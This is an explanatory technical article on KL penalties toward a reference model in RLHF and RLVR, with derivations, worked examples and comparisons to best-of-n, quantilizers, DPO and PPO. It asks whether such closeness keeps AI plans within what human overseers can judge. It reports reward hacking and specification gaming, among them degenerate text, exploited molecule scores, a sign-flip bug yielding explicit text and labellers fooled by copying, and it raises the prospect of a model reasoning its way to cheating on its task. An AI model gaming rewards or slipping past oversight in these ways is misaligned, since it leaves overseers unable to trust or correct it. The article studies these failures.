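# KL regularization toward a pretrained model as a limit on how novel its outputs become

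## What is a KL penalty, and why might it keep a model's outputs familiar?

A KL penalty is a term that developers subtract from the reward when they train a language model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The penalty grows as the model drifts from a fixed earlier version of itself, usually one trained mostly on human text. KL stands for Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who defined the measure of drift. Engineers adopted the penalty largely because models produced incoherent text without it. Some AI safety researchers have since given it a larger role, reasoning that if a model stays close to what people write, its plans should stay within the range that people can judge. Researchers disagree about whether this closeness limits how strange a model's behaviour can become.

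In pretraining, developers adjust a neural network to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large collection of text from the tokens before it. The resulting language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole sentence or essay. One can also treat the model as a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here the action is an output, and running the policy means drawing an output at random according to those probabilities.

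Reinforcement learning then needs a score, called the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Training uses these predictions because people could never read all the samples it requires. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the score, for instance by checking a mathematical answer or running code. In both cases, training maximizes a proxy reward, which only approximates the true utility, meaning what the designers want. Overoptimization occurs when training raises the proxy reward but lowers the true utility.

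### Measuring drift

The fixed model from which developers measure drift is the reference model. Write π for the policy in training and ρ for the reference. The KL divergence between them is a sum over all possible outputs y:

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y) · ln [ π(y) / ρ(y) ]

The KL divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely the policy makes an output than the reference does, averaged over the policy's own outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An output that the policy has made e times (about 2.72 times) as likely contributes one nat each time the policy produces it.

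Suppose the reference model answers a certain question plainly nine times in ten and with a joke one time in ten, and training moves the policy to an even split. Jokes are now five times as likely, and ln 5 is 1.61. Plain answers are five ninths as likely, and ln(5/9) is −0.59. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by how often the policy gives each kind of answer, so it is 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59, or 0.51 nats. It would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats, if the policy always joked, and only 0.11 nats if it never did.

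The penalty is therefore small for dropping a habit of the reference model and large for taking up something the reference rarely does. If the reference gives an output zero probability, a policy that ever produces it has infinite divergence. These results come from averaging over the policy's outputs, which gives the reverse KL. Averaging over the reference's outputs instead gives 0.37 nats for the even split and infinity for the policy that no longer produces jokes. Because the two directions give different values, the divergence is not a true distance, though practitioners often call it one.

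Nobody can compute the sum over all possible texts, so trainers estimate the divergence by sampling. As Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they sample an output from the policy, compute the difference between each token's log-probabilities under the two models, and add up the differences. They then average this total over many samples.

The objective of training is then

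expected reward − β · KL(π‖ρ)

where β is a number that the developers choose. Return to the jokes, and let a joke earn a reward of 1 and a plain answer 0. With β at 1, the best policy jokes about 23 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, it jokes more than 99.9 percent of the time. A KL penalty is therefore a price and not a wall: a large enough reward will pay for any departure to which the reference gives some probability. Developers who want a firm limit can set a KL budget instead, a cap on the total divergence over an output or an episode, though a cap too leaves open how the policy spends what it has.

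### Music, dialogue and language models

Control theorists had studied objectives of this form, under the name of KL control, before anyone applied them to text. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied them to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on melodies from 30,000 songs, then rewarded it for following some rules of composition, such as staying in key and not repeating notes too often. They kept the original network as an anchor because the hand-written rewards were incomplete, but they added the rewards because learning from songs alone had left 63 percent of the network's notes in excessively repeated runs. Training with both the rewards and the anchor reduced that figure to nearly zero, and listeners preferred the resulting melodies to the original network's. A comparison network trained on the rules alone moved so far from the original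 that its notes had a typical probability of about 0.026 under the original network, roughly what one would get by picking at random among the 38 available actions.

A second experiment in the same paper, on strings of characters that encode drug-like molecules, went less well. The network learned to raise its score by producing trivial molecules or long chains of carbon atoms, and the researchers had to add penalties against both. Even then, the anchored network tended to produce simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and a standard measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. Jaques and colleagues attributed this partly to the anchor itself, since carbon is very common in the original network's training data. A shortcut adds almost nothing to the divergence if the reference model already gives it a high probability.

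*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) next applied the penalty to dialogue, training chatbots on a fixed record of about 14,000 exchanges with people. The reward combined signs of enjoyment in the human replies (cheerful wording, laughter, length) with a bonus for asking questions. Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question on every turn and filled each turn to the maximum of 30 tokens, with sentences such as "where did you say to me?". With the penalty, its language stayed plausible and became more polite and cheerful. Human raters scored the chatbots trained with the penalty well above those trained without it, but not above the original chatbot from which training had started, so the penalty had prevented damage while the rewards had done little to improve quality.

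The dialogue work also offered an explanation of why a learner goes wrong without a KL penalty. The training method estimates the value of each possible next word, and these estimates are noisy for words and situations that the data hardly covers. A procedure that always picks the highest estimate will tend to pick overestimates, which draws it towards the words and situations with the least data. Penalizing divergence from a model of the data keeps the learner closer to cases where its estimates have some support.

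*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to a large pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Labellers picked the best of four candidate texts, a reward model learned from their choices, and the policy then trained against the reward model for two million episodes. The largest set of labels held only 60,000 comparisons, so the policy learned about human taste almost entirely through the reward model's generalization from a small sample. Runs with the same β ended at quite different divergences, so for some tasks the researchers adjusted β during training, raising it when the divergence exceeded a target and lowering it when the divergence fell short. For continuations of about 24 tokens, the target was 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for vivid description.

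Ziegler and colleagues gave several purposes for the penalty, two of which matter most here. The first is to keep the text fluent and on topic, since they asked labellers to judge style. When they removed the penalty and used a classifier of positive reviews as the reward, the model continued a passage about love with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which presumably scored well. The second is to keep outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. These were samples from the reference model, and the reward model's scores mean little on very different text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a later paper on the same method, also gives this second purpose.

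Another remedy for the second problem is to let the policy move and retrain the reward model on new comparisons of the policy's current outputs. Ziegler and colleagues found that this helped with summaries but made little difference to style. It takes a lot of work and still depends on labellers who can judge what they are shown.

An accident in the same project shows that a KL penalty can keep a model's text fluent without making it good. A programming error flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model sought the lowest human ratings while still keeping to natural language. Because the labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model learned overnight to write nothing else, whatever the opening passage. The researchers described the output as "maximally bad". If the error had affected only the reward, the result would probably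 have been gibberish.

As of 2026, Lambert calls the KL penalty the most popular form of regularization in RLHF. In *Lecture 10* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert adds that many RLVR recipes now leave it out.

### The safety argument

One can extend these practical reasons into a more ambitious claim about models far more capable than GPT-2. The argument has the following steps.

1. The pretrained model's outputs resemble human text, because it learned to predict human text.
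2. The penalty keeps the trained policy's outputs likely under the pretrained model.
3. Reward models, learned estimates of value and human overseers are reliable on outputs of that kind.
4. So a capable model trained in this way will rarely produce a plan that nobody can judge.

The argument has no single author. Parts of it came from a discussion of a result by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues, who showed that training with a KL penalty amounts to a form of Bayesian inference. On this reading, the reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the ideal result is the reference model updated on that evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a long analysis of how to use predictive models safely, presents the result as good news because a model that still forecasts text, conditioned on something, is easier to reason about than an agent that picks whatever scores highest.

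When Korbak and Ethan Perez presented this reading to alignment researchers in an online post, commenters disagreed about how important it was. One considered staying close to the original distribution something of a hack, and thought it would be better in the long run to capture what one cares about in the reward and optimize that. He still thought the penalty could make the policy change slowly enough for the reward model to keep up and perhaps, more speculatively, for a human overseer of limited ability to keep track as well. Another disagreed about the long run, arguing that if good feedback on hard questions (say, on whether a model is telling the truth) never becomes available, staying close to existing data is an important protection against optimizing bad feedback. Whether someone sees the penalty as temporary or permanent therefore depends on whether they expect human feedback to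 become good enough.

An essay on the same forum, *How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base model*, frames the safety claim with a thought experiment that predates language models. A man in a wheelchair is outside a burning building, and his mother is inside. He has a device that brings about whatever outcome he specifies, and he asks for his mother to be out of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear, which satisfies the request exactly. According to the essay, failures like this were common among the game-playing systems of the 2010s but are much less common among language models. It considers whether the way developers now train models could be the reason.

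The essay's answer is a tentative yes. Reinforcement learning methods now limit how much a policy's probabilities can change at once, and they work by shifting probability among things the policy already does. Suppose training has marked carrying the mother out by the front door as good and leaving her inside as bad. The policy will shift toward carrying her out. It will not start blowing up the house, even if that would score well, unless something similar has succeeded for it before. The essay claims that such failures are less likely, not that they are impossible.

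Much of the essay's evidence, though, concerns the size of each update rather than the total distance from the pretrained model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used, restrains how far each new version of the policy moves from the previous one, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. Only a penalty or cap tied to a fixed reference restrains the total change. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that an explicit penalty often makes little practical difference compared with simply stopping training once the divergence reaches some threshold. For the safety argument, whether the objective includes a KL term therefore matters less than how far the policy is from the pretrained model when training ends.

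The reference model is often not the raw pretrained model. According to Lambert, it is most often a model already tuned to follow instructions, and it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning, in which case its resemblance to human text needs to be checked. Overseers can also misjudge ordinary prose, as they did in the 2019 summarization experiments. Labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones in 96 percent of cases for Reddit posts and 84 percent for news articles, though the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers had used copying as a quick test of accuracy, and so had rewarded something other than the quality the researchers had in mind.

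### Three senses of "novel"

Whether likely outputs are also plans that people can judge depends on what "novel" means. An output may be novel because the reference model assigns it low probability, because no person has ever written it, or because acting on it would create a situation that nobody has met before and no evaluator has learned to assess.

Being improbable under the reference model is very often different from being absent from human writing. Almost any paragraph that a pretrained model generates is one that nobody has written, yet a policy identical to the reference has zero divergence whatever it generates. The penalty depends on the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. A particular text of 24 tokens may have a probability of less than one in a billion billion under the reference model, but it adds nothing to the penalty as long as the policy has not made it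 likelier. In the summarization results, the untouched pretrained model, at zero divergence, used the most wording that did not occur in the source, though it was accurate in only 6 of 30 summaries of each kind. Training on human preferences moved the policy away from the reference and made its wording less original. The trained model copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time from Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time from news articles.

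Improbable text need not have new effects. A string of repeated adverbs is wildly unlikely under any model of English, but nothing happens when someone reads it. The troubling case is probable text that does have new effects. "Open the gas valve" is an ordinary sentence that will have appeared in many manuals in a language model's training data, but its effects depend on the building and on who or what carries it out. A reader of the essay on load-bearing closeness raised much the same objection in a comment. On this view, the penalty works mostly from sentence to sentence. It keeps the model from babbling but does little to regulate its long-term plans, so the model could still write long and beautiful paragraphs whose natural conclusion is that it should cheat on its task. The essay partly concedes the point, saying that one would really want to minimize the change in the distribution over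 outcomes, whereas current methods restrain the distribution over actions.

The safety argument depends on outputs with new effects being rare, but the penalty measures only how improbable outputs are under the reference model. The argument therefore also requires that plans with unprecedented effects are usually improbable as text. This is somewhat plausible, because people who write about rescuing a parent from a fire seldom propose demolishing the house. A model of human text will therefore give that plan little probability, and a policy would have to diverge substantially from that model to adopt it regularly. The connection should be strongest where a model has to spell out its plan in words and people have written a lot about similar situations. It is weaker where the output is a short command to other software, since the same few characters can be harmless on one machine and ruinous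 on another. It is also weaker where a plan consists of many ordinary steps. The divergence can then stay small throughout, and someone who read the steps one at a time might approve them all without seeing their combined effect.

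## What does the penalty make a model converge to, and which other methods do the same?

Exactly one policy maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. A few lines of algebra give its formula, which shows what happens to an unusual output that earns a high reward.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Consider a single prompt, and write r(y) for the reward of output y. The objective in full is

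Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [ π(y) / ρ(y) ]

Both terms are averages over the policy's own outputs, so they fit into one sum. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the other logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) ln [ π(y) / ( ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The lower part of the fraction would be a probability distribution if its values added up to 1. Call their total Z, and divide by it:

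π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of this distribution, the objective is

β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The policy has no effect on the first term. The second term is at most zero, because a KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when π and π* are the same. So π* is the best policy. It gives each output its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert calls it the reward-tilted reference.

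Suppose the reference model gives a usual answer with probability 0.90, a less usual one with probability 0.099 and a rare one with probability 0.001, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 5. With β at 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 148, and the products are 0.900, 0.269 and 0.148. Dividing each product by their sum, 1.318, gives new probabilities of about 68, 20 and 11 percent. The policy still gives the usual answer about two times in three, and its divergence is only 0.49 nats, but the rare answer has gone from one time in a thousand to one in nine. Halving β to 0.5 squares the multipliers, so the rare answer's becomes 22,026. Its probability rises to 93 percent, and the divergence rises to 6.2 nats.

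With β at 10, the rare answer's multiplier is only 1.65, and the policy is hard to distinguish from the reference. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the output with the highest reward. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, they keep their relative probabilities from the reference. When the reward comes from a program that marks answers right or wrong, this limit is the reference model with its wrong answers removed.

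An output with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, whatever the multiplier, but this excludes almost nothing for a language model. At each step, the network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Exponentials are always positive, so every token, and therefore every sequence of tokens, gets some probability, however small. The GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it could produce about 10^113 different continuations of 24 tokens. Apart from rounding errors, it gave every one of them a positive probability, including instructions that nobody would want followed. Rewards can in principle make any of these continuations common.

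To exclude an output outright, a developer has to use the reward or filtering. A reward of minus infinity excludes the output by making its multiplier zero.

### The reward as evidence

The penalty can be read as Bayesian inference because this formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and divides by a constant. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) illustrates this with a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. When β is 1, exp(reward) is that probability, and π* is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. If one text has a 90 percent chance of being inoffensive and another has a 30 percent chance, the ratio of the first text's probability to the second's is three times as high under π* as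 under the reference model.

This reading depends on the choice of β. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is the same probability raised to the tenth power, and the first text gains on the second by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000. A Bayesian would update this strongly after ten independent judges had all approved the text, but here there is only one judge, and any error in its log-probability is multiplied by ten. A reward model trained on comparisons also usually has no natural scale, so developers choose how strong the "evidence" is. The result is most like a predictive model that has learned one more fact when the reward is a log-probability and β is close to 1.

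Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to explain why training needs the penalty. Without it, the objective is just the expected reward, and the best policy always produces the single highest-scoring text. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text. A chatbot with only one reply would be of little use, even if that reply were the best one. Even in translation and summarization, where there is a case for wanting only the best output, Korbak and colleagues note that a full distribution helps because it shows how uncertain the model is and because the single most likely output is often poor.

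Studies of translation, story generation, video captioning and several other tasks have reported repetitive or less fluent text from reward training. But the theorem describes the result of perfect optimization, and real training stops well before that. Lambert shows a run of about a million episodes on a 7-billion-parameter model, with β set to zero and a program checking the answers. The divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed, which Lambert considers healthy.

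The Bayesian reading also separates two ways training can go wrong. Developers may have specified the wrong target, π*, or the algorithm may have failed to reach it. Ziegler and colleagues measured how far a trained policy fell short of the target, using a reward they could compute exactly. To estimate the ideal policy's score, they drew many continuations from the reference model and reweighted them by exp(reward/β). After two million episodes, the trained policy still scored noticeably lower than the ideal one at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. They could not make this comparison at large divergences, because samples from the reference model rarely include the outputs that the ideal policy favours. Claims about π* therefore describe the optimum of the objective, which a trained model may not reach.

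### The penalty in practice

Z is another sum over every possible text, so trainers cannot compute π* directly. Instead, they sample outputs and reduce each one's score by β times the token-by-token estimate of the divergence. Suppose the policy gave the three tokens of a short reply probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and the reference gave them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The logarithms of the ratios are 1.10, 0 and −0.29, so the estimate for the reply is 0.81 nats. The third token lowers the total because the policy gave it a lower probability than the reference did. A single reply can have a negative total, although the average over all the policy's replies cannot be negative.

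How much a given β restrains the model depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model so that its scores had a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's outputs. For news summaries they fixed β at 0.1. If one summary scores one standard deviation above another, the ideal policy multiplies the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model by e^10, or about 22,000. For Reddit posts β was 0.03, which makes the factor about 300 trillion. These penalties were weak enough that a moderately better score could lead to a very large change in probability.

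They also altered the reference, dividing its logits by a temperature of 0.7 or 0.5 to get cleaner text. A temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio between any two next-token probabilities, so a token a thousand times less likely than another becomes a million times less likely. The reference therefore favored common wording more than the pretrained model did, which increased the penalty for departing from such wording.

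In the style tasks, a controller adjusted β to hold the divergence at its target. After each batch, it computed the relative error, (divergence − target)/target, limited it to ±0.2, and multiplied β by 1 plus a tenth of the result. If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, β rises by 1 percent. At 15 nats the relative error is 0.5, but the limit keeps the rise to 2 percent. If the divergence stayed there, β would double in about 35 batches. Lambert traces the idea to a version of PPO that doubled or halved its coefficient, and reports that developers who still use a penalty have mostly gone back to a small fixed β.

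With a controller, the penalty works much like a KL budget. The best policy within a budget has the same form as π*, with β set so that the policy's KL equals the budget. But the target applies to an average over many prompts and outputs. A policy can meet a target of 10 nats with a KL of 10 nats on every prompt, or with 100 nats on a tenth of the prompts and zero on the rest.

### Best-of-n sampling and quantilizers

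Developers can also get higher-scoring outputs without changing the model. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n outputs from the reference model and keep the one with the highest score. To find the divergence of this procedure, give each output a percentile u between 0 and 1 for how its score ranks among the reference's outputs. If no two outputs tie, the procedure returns an output at percentile u with n·u^(n−1) times its reference probability. The average logarithm of this ratio, over the outputs that the procedure returns, is

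ln n − (n−1)/n

Ties can only lower the figure. It is 1.4 nats for ten samples and 5.9 nats for a thousand.

Best-of-n closely resembles KL-penalized training. Its ratio n·u^(n−1) is exactly the ratio that π* would have if the reward were ln u, the logarithm of the percentile, and β were 1/(n−1). Unlike KL-penalized training, best-of-n depends only on an output's rank, so raising the score of an output that already ranks highest changes nothing. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times likelier, because it can only return one of its n draws.

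A quantilizer imposes this kind of limit by design. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, as an alternative to agents that maximize an imperfect goal. Such an agent, told to make money on the stock market, might crash the market if that were profitable. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, a quantilizer starts from a distribution over actions, such as one weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10 percent. For a language model, the distribution over actions is the reference model. When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the reference, and as q approaches zero, it always takes the best action to which the reference gives any probability.

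The forum entry *Quantilization* calls the method more a theoretical tool than a practical design. Language models have made it easier to approximate, since one can draw 1,000 outputs, score them and return one of the best 100 at random.

Dividing by q makes the selected probabilities add up to 1, so no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference model. The safety guarantee follows from this limit. Suppose each output has some nonnegative harm that isn't reflected in the score. Expected harm is the sum of each output's probability times its harm, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference model's. For a 0.1-quantilizer, that is at most ten times the reference model's expected harm, whatever the harm is and however inaccurate the score.

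The methods give quite different results on the example with three answers.

| Policy | Chance of the rare answer | Times likelier than under the reference | Average reward | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1% | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 11.3% | 113 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 93.1% | 931 | 4.69 | 6.2 |
| Best of 10 | 1.0% | 10 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Best of 1,000 | 63.2% | 632 | 3.53 | 4.6 |
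| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1.0% | 10 | 1.04 | 2.3 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10.0% | 100 | 1.40 | 2.4 |

The KL-penalized policy with β at 1 earns a similar reward to best-of-10 and has a smaller divergence. But it gets most of its reward from the rare answer, while best-of-10 gets nearly all of its reward from the less usual one. If the score of 5 is an error and the rare answer is harmful, the KL-penalized policy does about eleven times as much damage as best-of-10. A larger error widens this gap. Raising the rare answer's score from 5 to 10 increases its probability under the KL penalty from 11 to 95 percent, but doesn't change its probability under best-of-n or the quantilizer, since it was already ranked first.

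### Why a KL penalty has no such guarantee

A cap on every output's probability ratio also caps the divergence, because the divergence is an average of the logarithms of those ratios and cannot exceed the largest of them. But a cap on the divergence does not cap every ratio. The KL penalty applies only to the average, which a policy can keep low while making a few outputs much more likely, as long as it produces them only some of the time. Without ties, a quantilizer with a divergence of 0.49 nats would have q at about 0.61, and no output would become more than 1.6 times as likely. The KL-penalized policy has the same divergence but makes one output 113 times as likely.

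*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates a theorem of Taylor's that shows why the largest ratio matters. Suppose we know only that the reference model's average hidden harm is at most k. Then for any policy that produces only outputs the reference model could produce, the worst-case expected harm is k times the policy's largest ratio. This happens when all the harm falls on the output whose probability training raised by the largest factor. Among policies with the same largest ratio, the quantilizer earns the highest proxy reward, so no policy offers a better guarantee when this is all we know.

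In π*, the ratio of an output's probability to its probability under the pretrained model is exp(reward/β)/Z, which has no upper limit unless the reward has one. Even when the reward is bounded, the resulting cap is usually too high to be useful. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.05, a value Lambert cites from current training code, the cap is e^20, or about 485 million. Carey similarly objects that published algorithms that add an imitation term to the reward can incur arbitrarily severe losses when the reward is wrong. A chi-squared penalty, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm, penalizes large ratios much more heavily.

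The quantilizer's guarantee holds only if the hidden part of the true utility has an upper limit, as it does when the score leaves out only harms. If the hidden part can also include benefits of any size, a few very good actions may offset some terrible ones and make the reference model look harmless on average, and a quantilizer might select the terrible ones. Carey shows that only plain imitation then has any guarantee. The guarantee also depends on how safe the reference is. If a tenth of the reference's outputs are seriously harmful, "at most ten times worse" offers no protection.

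Repetition also weakens a quantilizer's guarantee. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. In text, applying a 0.5-quantilizer separately to each of 24 tokens guarantees only that no complete text becomes more than 2^24 (about 17 million) times as likely. To keep its original bound, the quantilizer has to select among complete outputs or, for an agent, complete plans.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three games in which the proxy reward was wrong. In one, the reward for a simulated hopping robot was how far it leaned forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. In another, the learner could score at pinball by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers, which learned from the top-scoring fraction of human demonstrations, beat the reward maximizers in all three games. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, a quantilizer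 with q at 0.01 was clearly better with the hopping robot, but quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two games. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, and quantilizers did not play better than imitation there. This may be because they were neural networks fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations, whereas the theorem assumes exact sampling from a known distribution.

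### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same π* as KL-penalized RLHF but does without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for π* and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β ln [ π*(y) / ρ(y) ] + β ln Z

Any policy can therefore be read as an implicit statement of which rewards would make it optimal. Z is unknown, but it is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one output from that of another. This is enough for learning from comparisons. The usual model of human choice, also standard for training reward models, gives the probability that a person prefers output A to output B as

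1 / ( 1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)) )

DPO replaces each reward with β times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model, then adjusts the policy to make the recorded human choices as likely as possible. Training needs only a dataset of comparisons, the policy and the reference model, with no sampling.

The shared optimum assumes that the comparisons determine the reward of every output that matters. Real datasets cover very few outputs, and the DPO objective depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios in each pair. Suppose the reference gives outputs A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the data contains only a preference for A over B. One policy changes the probabilities to 0.83, 0.07 and 0.10, and another changes them to 0.05, 0.004 and 0.946. Both raise the ratio of A to B by a factor of about ten, so DPO gives them almost the same loss. But the first has a divergence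 of 0.3 nats from the reference and the second has 2.0, because it nearly always produces C, which isn't in the comparisons. In DPO, β shapes the target, but no part of the objective measures how far the policy has moved on outputs outside the data. Lambert describes a common fix, which is to add a term that rewards the policy for keeping the preferred text likely in absolute terms.

### Limits on each step

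PPO limits only the size of each update. It usually compares each sampled token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the recent version that generated the batch. Once the ratio of the two differs from 1 by more than a threshold, commonly 20 percent, PPO removes the incentive to push it further. Older trust-region methods cap the average divergence between successive policies.

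These limits exist because a batch of samples gives little information about a policy very different from the one that produced it. They don't cap the total drift across rounds, which can grow quickly. If a token in some context becomes 20 percent likelier in each of forty rounds, it ends up about 1,500 times likelier, though no round has crossed the threshold. A penalty tied to a fixed reference would by then be 7.3 nats for that token and would grow with every further round, unless developers kept replacing the reference with the latest policy.

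How a step limit measures change also affects rare tokens. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization, a newer method that Lambert describes, replaces PPO's ratio of new to old probability with the absolute difference between them. A token that goes from 0.0001 to 0.001 becomes ten times likelier, which is far beyond PPO's threshold, but the absolute difference is only 0.0009. Using the difference makes training more stable, because ratios vary widely for tokens of very low probability. It also lets an unusual token become common in fewer steps.

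### Reverse and forward KL

The direction of the divergence matters in two places, and the first is the penalty itself. Suppose a policy behaves exactly like the reference 99 percent of the time, and the other 1 percent of the time produces one particular output that the reference almost never produces. Forward KL, which averages over the reference's outputs, is about 0.01 nats, and it stays there even if the reference gives the new output no probability. Reverse KL is 0.08 nats if the reference probability of the new output is one in a million, and it rises without limit as that probability approaches zero. Discouraging new behaviour therefore requires the reverse direction, because a forward penalty mainly discourages a model from dropping what it used to do.

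The direction of the KL divergence matters again when a model is fitted to a target. Since the objective equals a constant minus β KL(π‖π*), training with a KL penalty minimizes a reverse KL to π*. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict a fixed set of example texts, minimizes a forward KL to the distribution of those texts. Given the same target, both directions would produce the same model if it could match the target exactly. When it cannot, forward KL makes it spread its probability over everything in the target, at the risk of also covering poor outputs in between, while reverse KL lets it settle on some good outputs and neglect others. Korbak and colleagues note that Generative Distributional Control, which fits a reward-tilted target through forward KL, performs about as well as KL-penalized reinforcement learning. They conclude that the benefit comes from the target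 distribution, and that reinforcement learning is only one way of reaching it.

In experiments that Lambert summarizes, reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning did, even though supervised fine-tuning is meant to cover everything in its training data. In a visual navigation task, researchers trained models on directions such as "north" and tested them on directions such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8 to 91.8 percent, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3 percent. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes forward KL, which trains the model to cover the new examples, but those need not include anything it could do before. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples and mostly reweights what it already produces.

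Shenfeld and colleagues found that among policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach those closest to the original model, even without an explicit penalty. How much the model forgot correlated closely with how far it diverged from the original. Part of the restraint that people attribute to the KL penalty may therefore come from training on the model's own samples. However, this tendency only favors the nearest available solution, which will still be far from the original model if all the high-scoring solutions are.

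## How improbable an output can a given divergence pay for?

How far a policy must diverge from the reference model to adopt a behaviour depends on how often the reference model already shows it. A behaviour here is a class of outputs, such as all replies that contain a joke or all programs that delete a user's files. If the reference model produces an output in the class with probability p, and the trained policy does so with probability a, then p and a determine the minimum divergence.

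### The price of a behaviour

The divergence splits exactly into the following parts:

KL(π‖ρ) = a ln(a/p) + (1−a) ln((1−a)/(1−p)) + a·K₁ + (1−a)·K₂

K₁ is the divergence between the two models' choices inside the class, and K₂ is the divergence between their choices outside it. Neither can be negative. By dropping both, *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, obtains a lower bound:

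KL(π‖ρ) ≥ a ln(a/p) + (1−a) ln((1−a)/(1−p))

The bound leaves out changes in which jokes the model tells. Relative to the reference model that jokes one time in ten, a policy that jokes half the time has a divergence of 0.51 nats if it tells the same jokes in the same proportions. Now suppose the reference has only two jokes and uses them equally, while the policy always tells the first. K₁ is then ln 2, and the divergence rises to 0.86 nats. A measurement based only on how often each model jokes would still give 0.51. Grouping outputs can lower the measured divergence but never raise it, a result called the data processing inequality.

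The bound therefore holds for any class of outputs, including good behaviour and classes that nobody knows how to recognize, such as outputs that will eventually cause an accident. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses it to find the least divergence that will raise a model's success rate on a mathematics problem. If the reference solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a policy that solves it nine times in ten must diverge by at least 5.9 nats on that problem. AlphaGo's model of human play gave the program's famous move 37 a probability of about one in ten thousand, so playing it with certainty would require a divergence of 9.2 nats.

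A simpler version of the bound is easier to use. The right-hand side equals a ln(1/p) + (1−a) ln(1/(1−p)) minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability a. The term with 1−a is never negative, and the entropy is at most ln 2, so

a ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

Ziegler and colleagues set a target divergence of 10 nats for short cheerful texts. Within that limit, a behaviour with a reference probability of one in a thousand can become certain, since this requires only 6.9 nats. Making a one-in-a-million behaviour certain would require 13.8 nats, but at 10 nats the policy can still show it about 76 percent of the time. Even a behaviour with a reference probability of e^−100, or about 4 in 10^44, can reach 10 percent. These maximums, and those in the table, come from the exact bound; the simpler bound gives slightly higher figures.

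| Probability under the reference | Nats to make it certain | Maximum with 1 nat | Maximum with 10 nats | Maximum with 100 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 6.9 | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 9.5% | 76% | 100% |
| 1 in a trillion | 27.6 | 4.3% | 39% | 100% |
| e^−100 | 100 | 1.1% | 10% | 100% |

A policy can reach these maximums, but only by multiplying the probability of every output in the class by the same factor and scaling down all other probabilities evenly. The best policy under a KL penalty does this when the reward is 1 inside the class and 0 outside it.

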